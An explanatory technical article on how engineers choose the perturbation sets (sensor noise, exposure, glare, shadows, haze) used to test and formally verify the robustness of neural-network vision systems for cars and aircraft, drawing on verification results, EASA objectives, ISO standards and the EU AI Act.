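# Choosing the noise, shadows, glare and other conditions against which a vision system's robustness is analysed

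## What is a perturbation set, and what does a robustness guarantee say about it?

A vision system takes camera images and computes something a machine can act on, such as the class of an object ahead, an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline or a steering angle. Most current systems do this with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on example images. Such a network can perform well on images that resemble its training examples and still fail when low sun strikes the lens or a shadow falls across the runway, changes that a human pilot or driver would handle.

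Robustness means giving the right output despite such changes, and the word means little until someone specifies which changes count. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, lists brightness, contrast, rotation, white balance and photo filters as changes one might want a single image classifier to withstand, and acknowledges that nobody can list them all, so the analyst has to pick. Albarghouthi also considers choosing the property one of the hardest problems in the field, and the one researchers discuss least.

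### From a picture to a property

The analyst starts from a base image, x, a recorded or rendered picture with a known correct answer. The perturbation set, S(x), contains all the altered versions of x that the system must handle. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, describe it informally as the examples that count as equivalent to x. Equivalent here means that the same answer is correct for all of them. If x shows an aircraft on the tarmac, every image in S(x) must still show one clearly enough for a viewer to recognise it. This requirement is called label preservation. Fog thick enough to hide the aircraft violates it, because a viewer can no longer determine the answer from the picture.

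Most perturbation sets have a severity, one or more numbers that set how strong the change is, such as haze density or shadow depth. Researchers most often use the norm ball, S(x) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε}, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. Each pixel may therefore change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. A semantic perturbation has a few parameters with a physical meaning, which change many pixels together. The simplest example is uniform brightening, which adds one number b to every pixel.

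Conditions belong in the set because the system will meet them in use. Engineers describe that use in an operational design domain (ODD), the documented conditions in which they intend the system to work, and some standards require them to write one. An ODD covers more than weather. The vocabulary of ISO 34503, an international standard, includes road type and road geometry as attributes, and *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) accordingly treats a simulated highway and a simulated urban arterial as two separate ODDs. Because S(x) consists of images, somebody still has to turn the ODD's descriptions of the world, such as "light fog", into pixel values.

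With the set in hand, the local robustness property is short:

> For a given base image x, and for every x′ in S(x), the output f(x′) is acceptable.

Here f is the vision system. For a classifier, "acceptable" usually means the correct class. For a steering network, it can mean any angle within a tolerance of the right one. The property must hold for every member of the set, so a single failure makes it false, however rarely that member would occur on a real road. The property also concerns only one base image, so a proof about one photograph of an aircraft covers that photograph and its altered versions, but not the next frame of the same video.

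### A classifier with three pixels

A simple classifier shows how much a robustness guarantee depends on the perturbation set S(x). It reads three pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and computes the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃. Its answer is correct as long as the score is positive. The base image is (0.6, 0.4, 0.3), which scores 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.7. The calculations below ignore clipping, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

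| Condition | Altered image | Score | Answer turns wrong when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightening by b | (0.6 + b, 0.4 + b, 0.3 + b) | 0.7 | never |
| Independent noise of up to ε per pixel | at worst (0.6 − ε, 0.4 + ε, 0.3 + ε) | 0.7 − 6ε | ε reaches 0.7/6 ≈ 0.117 |
| Shadow that removes a fraction s of the light on pixel 1 | (0.6(1 − s), 0.4, 0.3) | 0.7 − 1.8s | s reaches about 0.39 |
| Glare that adds g to pixels 2 and 3 | (0.6, 0.4 + g, 0.3 + g) | 0.7 − 3g | g reaches about 0.233 |

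Brightening has no effect because the weights sum to zero, so pixels 2 and 3 lower the score by as much as pixel 1 raises it. Noise lowers the score most per unit of change because the worst noise darkens the pixel with the positive weight and brightens the other two, and all three changes reduce the score. An analyst could therefore correctly report the same classifier as perfectly robust after choosing brightening, or as fragile after choosing a norm ball of radius 0.12.

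A real network shows the same split. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, examined an Airbus prototype that sorts small grey images from taxiing videos into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. The network has roughly 8,000 ReLUs, operations that replace negative numbers with zero. Because the property is local, the team had to check it separately for each test image. Of the 1,097 images whose analysis finished in the time allowed, the network provably kept its answer on 958 under any brightness shift of up to 0.5, half the range from black to white, and on 235 under independent noise of 0.05 per pixel.

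### Testing, falsification and formal verification

There are three ways to examine the property, and they support different conclusions. Testing runs the system on chosen members of S(x). It takes little computation and uses the real system, but it leaves the gaps between the chosen points unexamined. Ghalan and colleagues found failures in such gaps. They trained small steering networks in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and blended clear and foggy frames from the same camera position, with a parameter s running from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog). They computed the average steering error that the fog caused along the road, as a fraction of what the car could tolerate. On the urban arterial, for a network trained only in clear weather, this error was 0.69 at full fog, which is within the limit, but 1.01 at s = 0.41. With low sun instead of fog, it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at s =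 0.60. The network would have passed a check of the two end points alone in both conditions, yet in both the simulated car left its lane on every lap.

Falsification replaces the fixed list of test points with a directed search for a failure. Wong and Kolter write the usual form as an optimisation problem of finding the x′ in S(x) that maximises the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that increases the loss most and moves it back into the set whenever it leaves. For a whole vehicle, the search usually runs in a simulator, over quantities such as sun angle. A failure found this way proves that the system is not robust to everything in the set. If the search finds no failure, one may still exist, and how much reassurance the result gives depends on how good the search was.

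Formal verification proves that the property holds for every image in S(x), including those never tested. The usual technique is bound propagation, which takes a range for each pixel instead of a single value and works out, layer by layer, the range that each number inside the network can take. In the simplest version, which Albarghouthi sets out as interval arithmetic, a weighted sum is lowest when each input is at whichever end of its range makes the sum smaller, and a ReLU applies to the two ends of a range separately. The final ranges may be wider than the true ranges but never narrower. If the lowest score in the correct class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range, the property holds for the whole set.

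The extra width can make a proof fail, as it does for the three-pixel classifier. If b runs from 0 to 0.3, the pixel ranges are 0.6 to 0.9, 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6. Interval arithmetic then puts the lowest score at 1.8 − 1.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, although the true score is always 0.7. It ignores that the pixels brighten together, so it combines a dark pixel 1 with a bright 2 and 3, an image outside the set. One remedy, called branch and bound, is to cut the range of b in half and bound each half separately, which raises the lowest score to 0.25 in both and completes the proof. Another is linear bound propagation, which carries each bound as a linear expression in the inputs, so that 3b − 2b − b cancels.

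A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, can therefore return three results:

- *Verified*: the property holds for every member of the set.
- *Counterexample*: the verifier has found a particular member with an unacceptable output, which anyone can check by running the network on it. For noise of up to 0.12 in the three-pixel case, (0.48, 0.52, 0.42) is one, with a score of −0.02.
- *Unknown*: the bounds were too loose or the time ran out, and the image may be robust or not.

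Papers often print "UNSAT" for verified and "SAT" for a counterexample, because the verifier looks for a member of the perturbation set that violates the property, and the query is satisfiable if one exists. For the Airbus classifier at noise 0.05, the verifier proved 235 images robust, found counterexamples for 325, and reached no verdict on the other 537. The number of robust images is therefore at least 235, since some of those without a verdict may also be robust.

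Verifiers now usually avoid the third result on networks of moderate size. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on eleven teams' tools and thousands of instances, each made up of one network, one property and one time limit. Many instances use image classifiers, while others use controllers and other networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, ran a gradient search and then bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% of the winner's count, but only 544 proofs, about 27%, so counterexamples are evidently easier to find than proofs. Even α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 properties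 undecided, after 1,000 seconds each, on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust.

Failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists. SobolBox, another entry in the competition, samples the network and optimises from the most promising samples. It reports that a property holds when the output range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, because the range comes only from inputs the tool tried and may be narrower than the true range.

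A network described as "verified" may still misbehave in deployment, because the proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed network runs in rounded computer arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic on the machine where they run and misbehave depending on what they detect. These networks misled every verifier tested. Because they were deliberately built to mislead, they show that the problem exists but provide little evidence of how often it affects ordinary networks.

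A successful proof is also called a certificate. Ghalan and colleagues point out that the word has no regulatory meaning here. A certificate is a true statement about the stated set, and a separate argument is needed to establish what it implies for a whole vehicle in motion.

### Two ways to choose the wrong set

A perturbation set can leave out conditions that occur in practice. Wong and Kolter define a measurable requirement for coverage, the *necessary subset* property. If x̃ is a real altered picture of the scene in x, such as the same room under a different lamp, the set meets the requirement at error δ when it contains some x′ within distance δ of x̃. If it contains no such x′, the certificate is still true but doesn't cover that lamp. Sets that each cover one condition can also omit combinations of them. For example, an analyst might verify the three-pixel classifier for shadows of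 up to 30% and separately for glare of up to 0.2, with lowest scores of 0.16 and 0.10. If a low sun then casts a 25% shadow on pixel 1 and adds 0.1 of glare to the other two, the score is 0.7 − 0.45 − 0.3 = −0.05, and the classifier gets the image wrong. Neither proof applies, because neither set contains images with both shadow and glare.

A perturbation set can also include images that no camera could form. Albarghouthi gives the extreme case of a norm ball of radius 1 around a handwritten 7, which includes the all-black and all-white images, for which it makes no sense to require the answer "7". If the proof succeeds anyway, the guarantee just covers more images than it needed to. If it fails, the counterexample may be an image the system will never see. The brightness formula in the Airbus study adds its constant without clipping, so a shift of −0.5 takes a pixel of average brightness,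 about 0.26, to −0.24, which is darker than black. The 958 proofs still hold, but some of the 139 counterexamples may be impossible images like this, in which case the count understates the network's robustness to real changes of light.

Enlarging a ball to include an omitted condition tends to bring in impossible images as well. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a ball wide enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera can produce. In the three-pixel case, a 30% shadow darkens pixel 1 by 0.18, so the ball needs a radius of 0.18 to contain it. The classifier gets the shadowed image right, with a score of 0.16. Its worst score over the ball is −0.38, at (0.42, 0.58, 0.48), where pixel 1 has darkened and its two neighbours have brightened by the same amount, which no shadow would do.

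## How do engineers decide which conditions belong in the set?

No document lists every condition that a given camera will meet, so engineers collect candidates from several sources and then remove some. They usually draw on the operational design domain (ODD), hazard checklists, accident records and the lists of effects available in image-altering software. Unlike an ODD, these software lists already describe effects on pixels, but someone has to check whether those effects occur on the road or runway in question.

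### The operational design domain

ISO 34503 sorts the attributes of a driving ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. The environmental conditions include weather, particulates such as fog and dust, and illumination, which covers the sun's elevation and its position relative to the vehicle. The manufacturer lists the values and ranges of these attributes that the system must handle. Glare and shadow arise only from combinations of attributes, so an engineer who considers each attribute separately can miss them. For example, low sun in front of the vehicle produces glare, and low sun beside a row of buildings produces long shadows across the lane.

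Existing ODD definitions are also often ambiguous, according to *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation*. This makes it hard to check whether a dataset contains the conditions a definition describes. For example, two engineers can agree to include "light rain" but disagree about which images show it.

Under ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on "safety of the intended functionality", engineers look for conditions that could cause hazardous behaviour in a system where nothing has broken. The standard defines a triggering condition as a specific condition in a scene that sets off a reaction leading to such behaviour. To list these conditions, engineers start with the function and the known weaknesses of its sensors and software, then ask what could provoke a dangerous reaction. For automatic braking, one might be a dark shadow that the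 software misidentifies as an obstacle. The standard also distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones, and a perturbation set can contain only the known ones.

A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. exida (2025), a functional-safety consultancy, dates it to December 2024 and lists clauses on deriving safety requirements, data, safety analysis, and verification and validation. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, considers ISO 21448 and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, insufficient for data-driven AI. It also says that specifying the ODD mathematically is complex. The source is a flyer for TNO's own services, but the complaint about ambiguous driving ODDs is consistent with its view.

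### EASA's objectives for aircraft

Aviation guidance is more explicit about the step from the world to the camera. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper gives numbered objectives for companies that will seek approval. It distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the "AI/ML constituent", the part that contains the trained model. Four objectives bear directly on the choice of conditions:

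- DA-03: the applicant should write down a "set of parameters pertaining to the AI/ML constituent ODD" and, where applicable, link each one to its counterpart in the system's operational domain.
- DA-07: the applicant should validate these requirements. EASA expects subject-matter experts to review whether the parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies are correct and complete.
- LM-12: the applicant should verify and document the "stability of the trained model, covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD".
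- LM-13: the applicant should carry out and document "verification of the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions".

The notes to DA-03 add parameters that a weather list would omit, including the camera's brightness and contrast characteristics and blur from vibration. Under LM-12, EASA gives sensor noise as an example of a fluctuation to check. Under LM-13, it gives snow and fog as examples. It also includes inputs outside the expected data and "adversarial" cases, which the requirements do not describe but which may disrupt the model. EASA considers formal methods promising for LM-13, but so far limited to local evaluations, meaning proofs around one base image at a time.

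EASA also lets the applicant make the constituent's ODD narrower than the system's domain, limiting it to conditions where the model performs well enough. This is sensible engineering, but it can make a robustness result circular. If a landing camera fails in haze, its developer can remove haze from the ODD and then report that the camera is robust throughout its ODD. The result is useful only if the aircraft stops relying on the camera when haze appears. DA-02, an objective on capturing requirements, accordingly includes monitoring the ODD in operation. Excluding a condition from the perturbation set can therefore mean more work on other parts of the aircraft.

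Ranges can also depend on one another. For example, an ODD might permit a sun elevation of 5° when the sun is behind the aircraft but require at least 15° when it is ahead. A perturbation set with separate intervals for elevation and direction would include low sun straight ahead, which the ODD excludes. A counterexample found there would not show that the system fails in permitted operation.

*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) points out that EASA gives developers the properties an ODD must have but no guidance on its format or how to write it. The ODD also guides the selection and collection of training data, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains. If a condition is left out of the ODD, it can therefore be missing from the training images, the test images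 and the perturbation set together, and comparing the three will not reveal the gap.

As one check, EASA suggests dividing the range of each operating parameter into intervals and counting the images in every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly; five parameters with ten intervals each give 100,000. EASA commissioned the MLEAP consortium (Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis) to research such methods. The *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) found that no method was sufficient alone and that all those tested needed expert analysis. The consortium also separates image perturbations into pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario levels, which helps engineers see when a set is lopsided. A set containing only noise and brightness changes, for example, would include nothing at the object or scene level.

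These objectives are still guidance. EASA's rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, builds on Issue 2, and EASA published the first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses and that a second proposal, for individual aviation domains, would follow. EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June, extending it to advanced automation and further AI techniques, and took comments until 12 August.

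### Hazard checklists

An ODD records the conditions that its writers thought of. A hazard checklist makes them consider others, using a procedure called HAZOP (hazard and operability study). *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes how a team divides a system into nodes, gives each node attributes, and combines every attribute with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of" and "other than". Each combination is a possible deviation, and the team decides whether it is meaningful.

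Zendel and colleagues (2015) adapted the method to cameras in *CV-HAZOP*. Their nodes follow the path from light to decision: light source, medium, object, observer and algorithm. They combined these nodes with guide words to produce a public checklist of more than 900 hazards, meant to show what is missing from test data. The entries here use glare at a runway to illustrate the method and do not reproduce the published list.

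| Part of the process | Attribute and guide word | Deviation | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Position, "other than" | The sun is low and directly ahead | Saturated pixels hide whatever is behind them |
| Medium | Scattering, "more" | Haze scatters sunlight into the lens | A pale veil reduces contrast over a wide area |
| Object | Reflectance, "more" | A wet runway acts as a mirror | A bright streak covers the painted markings |
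| Observer | Light paths, "as well as" | Light bounces between lens elements | Ghost spots appear away from the sun |
| Observer | Exposure, "less" | Automatic exposure reacts to the bright area | The rest of the picture darkens |
| Algorithm | Detected edges, "as well as" | The software finds the streak's edges along with the real lines | None, but the position estimate may be wrong |

The word "glare" now covers five different changes to the image, which need different formulas. A network may tolerate the veil but fail when the exposure drops. The algorithm entry changes no pixels, so it adds nothing to S(x), but it suggests an output error to look for.

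Many entries in a grid of this size are irrelevant to any one camera, but someone has to read them all. Williams (2025) instead arranges causes as trees, in the Self-Environment-Target framework. Its three branches are the observing system, its surroundings and the thing it observes. For glare, a scratched lens cover would go under Self, low sun under Environment and wet paint under Target. A tree is quicker to read than a grid but easier to leave incomplete, because no guide word makes the team consider a branch that nobody has drawn.

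### Accident records

Checklists identify possible problems, and accident records add some evidence of which ones have occurred. The list of contributory factors that British police began using for road collisions in 2005 has separate codes for dazzling sun, dazzling headlights, a dirty or scratched windscreen, and rain, sleet, snow or fog. One lane-detection benchmark includes shadows among the categories its designers chose using crash data. Engineers can count the coded accidents for each condition, and the counts can justify giving dazzle a higher priority than something rarer.

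Accident records give engineers good reason to include a condition, but a low count is weak evidence that a condition can be left out. The counts describe human drivers, who can lower a visor or remember where the lane was, while a camera may be able to do neither. Cameras also fail in ways that people do not, such as by changing exposure for the whole scene because of one bright patch, and old records have no code for that. The counts also depend on how often people drive in the condition. A thousand dazzle accidents would mean something different in a region where drivers face low sun every day than in one where they rarely do.

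### Software catalogues and selection bias

The quickest source of conditions is a software library that can already alter images. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) reviewed the research literature for *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* and identified 38 categories of perturbation, all of which exposed failures in their tests. The list is a useful inventory of what researchers have implemented, but it is weak evidence that the conditions it includes are common on roads, and even weaker evidence that those it omits are rare.

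The documentation for the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), an open-source library, lists both risks and the tools for simulating them, so readers can see how the two differ. Its *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* describes twenty risk factors in detail, with the effect of each and the function that simulates it, if there is one.

| Group | Factors described | With an NRTK function | Without one |
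|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | 5 | Vibration, defocus, sensor noise, turbulence, radial distortion | None |
| Environment | 4 | Mist, fog or snow; water droplets on the lens | Dirt on the lens, clouds |
| Photometric | 4 | Extreme illumination | Shadows, glint and glare, night mode |
| Geometric | 1 | None | Unfamiliar viewing angle |
| Data integrity | 6 | None | Incorrect metadata, burned-in metadata, compression errors, feed failures, unstable frame rate, sudden camera motion |

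Twelve of the twenty factors have no function. An engineer who built a perturbation set from the available functions would cover every optical factor in the table but omit shadows and glare. The documentation says glare can obscure targets and upset automatic exposure, so its absence is more likely due to the difficulty of simulating it than to a judgement that it is harmless. Defocus can be simulated by applying a formula to the picture, but a realistic shadow depends on the position of the sun and the shapes of objects, which a single photograph may not reveal. NRTK can call a second library, Albumentations, which draws shadows and sun flares but places them at random instead of deriving them from the scene.

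Verifiers introduce a similar bias, because bound propagation is easiest when each pixel depends linearly on the condition's severity, as it does for the brightness shifts and independent noise in the Airbus taxiing study. A shadow with a movable edge is harder, because a pixel changes abruptly from lit to dark as the edge passes over it. The Airbus brightness proofs cover a condition that is easy to encode and do not extend to a hangar's shadow across half the picture.

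Engineers can limit the bias towards conditions their software supports by writing the candidate list before they open it. If no function or encoding exists for a condition, they should keep it on the list and mark it "not examined". Deleting it would make it look as though they had judged the condition unimportant, when in fact their tools could not analyse it.

### What standards and the law require

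ISO/IEC 24029-2 and the draft of Part 3 leave the choice of conditions to others. Part 2, published in 2023, covers the selection and use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It assumes that the user can state the domain over which a property should hold. The draft of Part 3 defines stability as invariant output "under specified perturbations on input".

The EU AI Act is broader. Its robustness duty applies to high-risk systems, which include AI safety components of products, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness and be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. The article does not list natural image changes or set a threshold. The only altered inputs it identifies are deliberate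 attacks, in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity. It also directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

The missing detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards. A provider that complies with them counts as fulfilling the Act's requirements, according to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so whoever writes the standards greatly influences what robustness means in practice. In *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue that the planned standards are still too general to provide this detail. They separate "robustness of what", the performance that must stay stable, from "robustness to what", the perturbations the system must withstand. Which perturbations matter depends on the use case, the data and the model. For example, a medical scanner may need to tolerate changes in radiation dose, which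 are irrelevant to a taxiing aircraft.

The text of Article 15 supports their complaint. But a list long enough to cover every product would be mostly irrelevant to each one, so the Act should not have included a universal list. Tamponi and colleagues propose common principles, domain-specific standards under these that identify the relevant risks, and a shared repository of methods that providers can update. For vision systems, a domain standard could at least require a written reason for every omitted condition, which an auditor could easily check.

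The Act reaches aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response, so a runway camera will meet the duty through aviation rules. The rules for machinery have also changed. The Council gave final approval to a package of amendments in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The package removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to put AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation, according to Ståhl and Romani's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026). They give the example of a forklift whose emergency brake fails because its AI does not recognise a person. Neither route yet gives the forklift's designer a list of lighting conditions.

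### A worked selection for a runway camera

A camera can help an aircraft land by estimating the aircraft's position relative to the runway. EASA has worked through a similar case, a visual landing guidance system, and AIN's *EASA Addresses Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Updated Concept Paper* (2024) gives that system's limits as hard-surface runways in daytime visual conditions. Engineers can start selecting conditions from this short description of the operational design domain (ODD).

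The ODD term "daytime" includes times when the sun is low, so engineers consider how a low sun affects each part of the imaging process and identify glare and shadows as candidates. "Visual conditions" exclude dense fog but allow haze, and "hard-surface" includes wet asphalt, which can reflect the sun. The engineers then add camera effects from the EASA notes and remaining candidates from the NRTK table. For each candidate, they ask whether it can occur within the ODD, whether the correct position stays the same and can still be recovered, and whether the condition changes a single image.

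| Candidate | Decision | Listed perturbation, or reason for exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | Include | Saturated disc, veil and ghost spots, with sun position as a parameter |
| Sun reflected from wet asphalt | Include | Bright streak on the runway, linked to the same sun position |
| Shadow across the runway | Include | Darkened region with a movable edge |
| Haze | Include | Loss of contrast with distance, down to the minimum visibility in the ODD |
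| Exposure error and sensor noise | Include | Global brightness change, plus pixel noise |
| Vibration | Include | Blur with variable length and direction |
| Dense fog | Exclude | Outside the ODD, so the aircraft must detect it and stop using the estimate |
| Night | Exclude | Outside the ODD, but dusk needs a stated boundary |
| Snow hiding the runway edges and markings | Exclude | The correct position may no longer be recoverable, so the ODD needs a limit on snow cover |
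| Different approach angle | Exclude | The correct answer changes, so engineers should add base images from that angle |
| Frozen video feed | Exclude | The single image is unaltered, so a timing check must catch the fault |
| Metadata printed over the picture | Exclude | The camera in this example supplies a clean feed |

Several of the conditions excluded from the set still need to be handled elsewhere in the project. Dense fog belongs among the out-of-domain tests for LM-13. Snow needs to be addressed in the ODD, which doesn't currently rule it out, because a snow-covered runway can be hard-surfaced and in bright daylight. The approach angle matters too, but the correct output changes if the aircraft is 10 metres further left, so a property that requires the output to stay the same would be wrong.

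Low sun, its reflection and the shadow must share one sun position. If engineers varied each independently, the set would include impossible images in which the sun is ahead and shadows fall towards it. Analysing each alone would miss the evening landing in which all three appear together. Engineers must decide separately how strong each condition may become, because the operational design domain (ODD) sets this only for haze, through the visibility limit.

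NRTK has functions for haze, brightness, noise and vibration, but none for the first three rows of the table. A team short of time would be tempted to drop those three, even though they are the most closely tied to the low sun that "daytime" includes. They should stay marked "include" in the record, with "not examined" beside them until someone writes the formula or renders the images.

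## How are sensor noise, exposure and camera changes turned into a set?

A camera pixel counts light. Photons arrive at random, so two pictures of an unchanging scene give slightly different counts, a variation that engineers call shot noise. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, shot noise has a standard deviation of √N, so it grows with the light received. The electronics that read out the pixel add read noise, which stays about the same size whether the pixel is bright or dark. The two are independent, so their variances add:

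> σ² = N + r²

Here r is the read noise in electrons. If r is 5 and a white pixel holds 10,000 electrons, the white pixel's noise has a standard deviation of 0.010 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A pixel at 1% of that brightness holds 100 electrons, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.0011. The dark pixel's noise is larger relative to its signal (11% against 1%) but smaller in absolute terms.

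If a scene has a sixteenth of the light, the camera may multiply the signal by 16 to keep the picture equally bright. The white pixel then holds only 625 electrons, and its noise rises to 0.041. An engineer must therefore state how dark the scene may get and how the camera compensates when setting a noise level. Elboher and colleagues likewise separate noise inherent to the sensor and its electronics from noise due to conditions such as low light, and point out that noise reduction and knowledge of the camera can remove some of the noise.

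A norm ball differs from this physics in two ways. It gives every pixel the same limit ε, which is easy to fix because bound propagation accepts a different range for each pixel. It also has a fixed boundary, but random noise does not, so the engineer must decide how much of the noise the ball should contain.

### How large a ball does random noise need?

Take a grey image of 32×32 pixels, 1,024 in all, and add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each. The noisy image lies in a ball of radius R only if all 1,024 pixels stay within R of their original values. For the ball to contain 99% of noisy images, R must satisfy

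> (2Φ(R/0.02) − 1)^1024 = 0.99

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Each pixel may then exceed R only about once in 100,000 images, which puts R at 4.42 standard deviations, or 0.088. The radius grows slowly with the size of the image, reaching about 5.7 standard deviations for a million pixels.

A ball of that radius contains much more than noise, because every pixel can be at its limit at once, in whichever direction harms the network most. Consider a score that adds half of the pixels and subtracts the other half. Random noise moves this score by about 0.02 × √1,024 = 0.64 (one standard deviation), since most of the pixel errors cancel. The worst image in the ball moves it by about 90, or 141 standard deviations, which no sensor will ever do by chance. The ball also contains a uniform brightening of 0.088, which noise is equally unlikely to produce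 but an ordinary change of exposure could.

An engineer can shrink the set by also limiting the total size of the noise, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A limit of about 0.67 still includes 99% of noisy images. It reduces the worst shift in the score to about 22, or 34 standard deviations, which is much smaller than before but still far larger than random noise would cause.

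### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

For random noise, it is more natural to ask how often the system fails. A probabilistic guarantee has the form

> P(f(x + noise) is acceptable) ≥ 1 − p

and engineers can support it by sampling. If the network answers correctly on 3,000 noisy copies of a base image, they can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%. Small values of p are expensive to establish this way. A camera running at 30 frames a second, with one failure per million frames, would fail about every nine hours, and ruling out that rate for a single base image takes about three million samples without an error.

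A proof over the norm ball also implies a probabilistic guarantee, though it might be weaker than expected. If the network is correct throughout the ball of radius 0.088, it is correct on at least 99% of noisy images. Lowering the bound on failures to one in a million requires a radius of about 0.122. A counterexample in the ball is almost no evidence of how the network performs under random noise, because it may be a coordinated pattern that noise never produces.

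Randomised smoothing instead uses noise to obtain a guarantee. It feeds the network many noisy copies of the image, takes the most common answer, and derives a radius within which no change to the original image could alter that answer. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* describes the usual trade-off, in which a small noise variance gives high accuracy at small radii but large radii need a large variance. The guarantee covers the voting system, not the original network, and has a small chance of being wrong because it comes from sampling. Hu, Liu and Zhao (2023), in *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, consider probabilistic guarantees insufficient for safety-critical uses because some certificates will be false.

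That objection is persuasive for camera motion or exposure, since a camera can stay at its worst setting for minutes, but less so for sensor noise, which is random and changes with every frame. For noise, a sampled failure rate with a stated confidence is closer to what an engineer needs to know than a verdict on whether the system is robust to every perturbation in a ball.

### Brightness, contrast and exposure

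Elboher and colleagues write brightness and contrast as one-parameter formulas. With xᵢ for a pixel of the base image and x′ᵢ for the altered one, they are:

> Brightness: x′ᵢ = xᵢ + b, with b between −β and β
>
> Contrast: x′ᵢ = μ + c(xᵢ − μ), with c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ

Here μ is a fixed average pixel value, 0.2585 in their study. Setting c below 1 moves every pixel towards μ, and at c = 0 the image is a uniform grey that contains no information about the correct answer.

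Most verifiers take a range for each network input and have no built-in way to represent brightness, so the team put a new layer in front of the network. For brightness, this layer takes the base image and one extra input, b, and adds b to every pixel. The base pixels are fixed and only b has a range, so the verifier checks a line of images instead of a 1,024-dimensional box. If the pixels may also vary by ε, the same layer covers brightness and noise together.

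When the change is in contrast, the layer's only input is c, which it multiplies by xᵢ − μ before adding μ. The base image is therefore part of the layer's weights, so each image needs its own network. This setup also has no immediate way to include noise, because the verifier would have to multiply c by a pixel that also varies, and verifiers typically support only linear operations here. In the three-pixel example from earlier, with μ = 0.4, the pixels become 0.4 + 0.2c, 0.4 and 0.4 − 0.1c. The score is 0.7c, so the answer is right for every positive c.

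Both formulas only approximate a change of exposure. Doubling the exposure time doubles the light at every pixel, which multiplies the raw values, as in the contrast formula with μ = 0. Adding a constant is closer to the effect of stray light or a wrongly set black level. Cameras usually apply a tone curve afterwards. With a typical curve, which raises values to the power 1/2.2, doubling the light multiplies the stored value by about 1.37.

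Overexposed pixels are also clipped at 1. The Airbus formulas omit this clipping, but verifiers can handle it because it can be written as ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which equals 0 when z is below 0, z when z is between 0 and 1, and 1 when z is above 1. An engineer who wants to analyse exposure should multiply the pixel values and then clip them.

### The Airbus taxiing classifier

For their 2024 study, Elboher and colleagues took images from ATTOL, an Airbus project on autonomous taxi, take-off and landing, for which the company recorded video on 400 flights over two years. They cropped 224×224-pixel squares around objects and shrank them to 32×32. The network, which Airbus does not intend to use in a product, correctly classified 1,145 of the 1,342 unperturbed test images (85.3%), and the team analysed only those 1,145.

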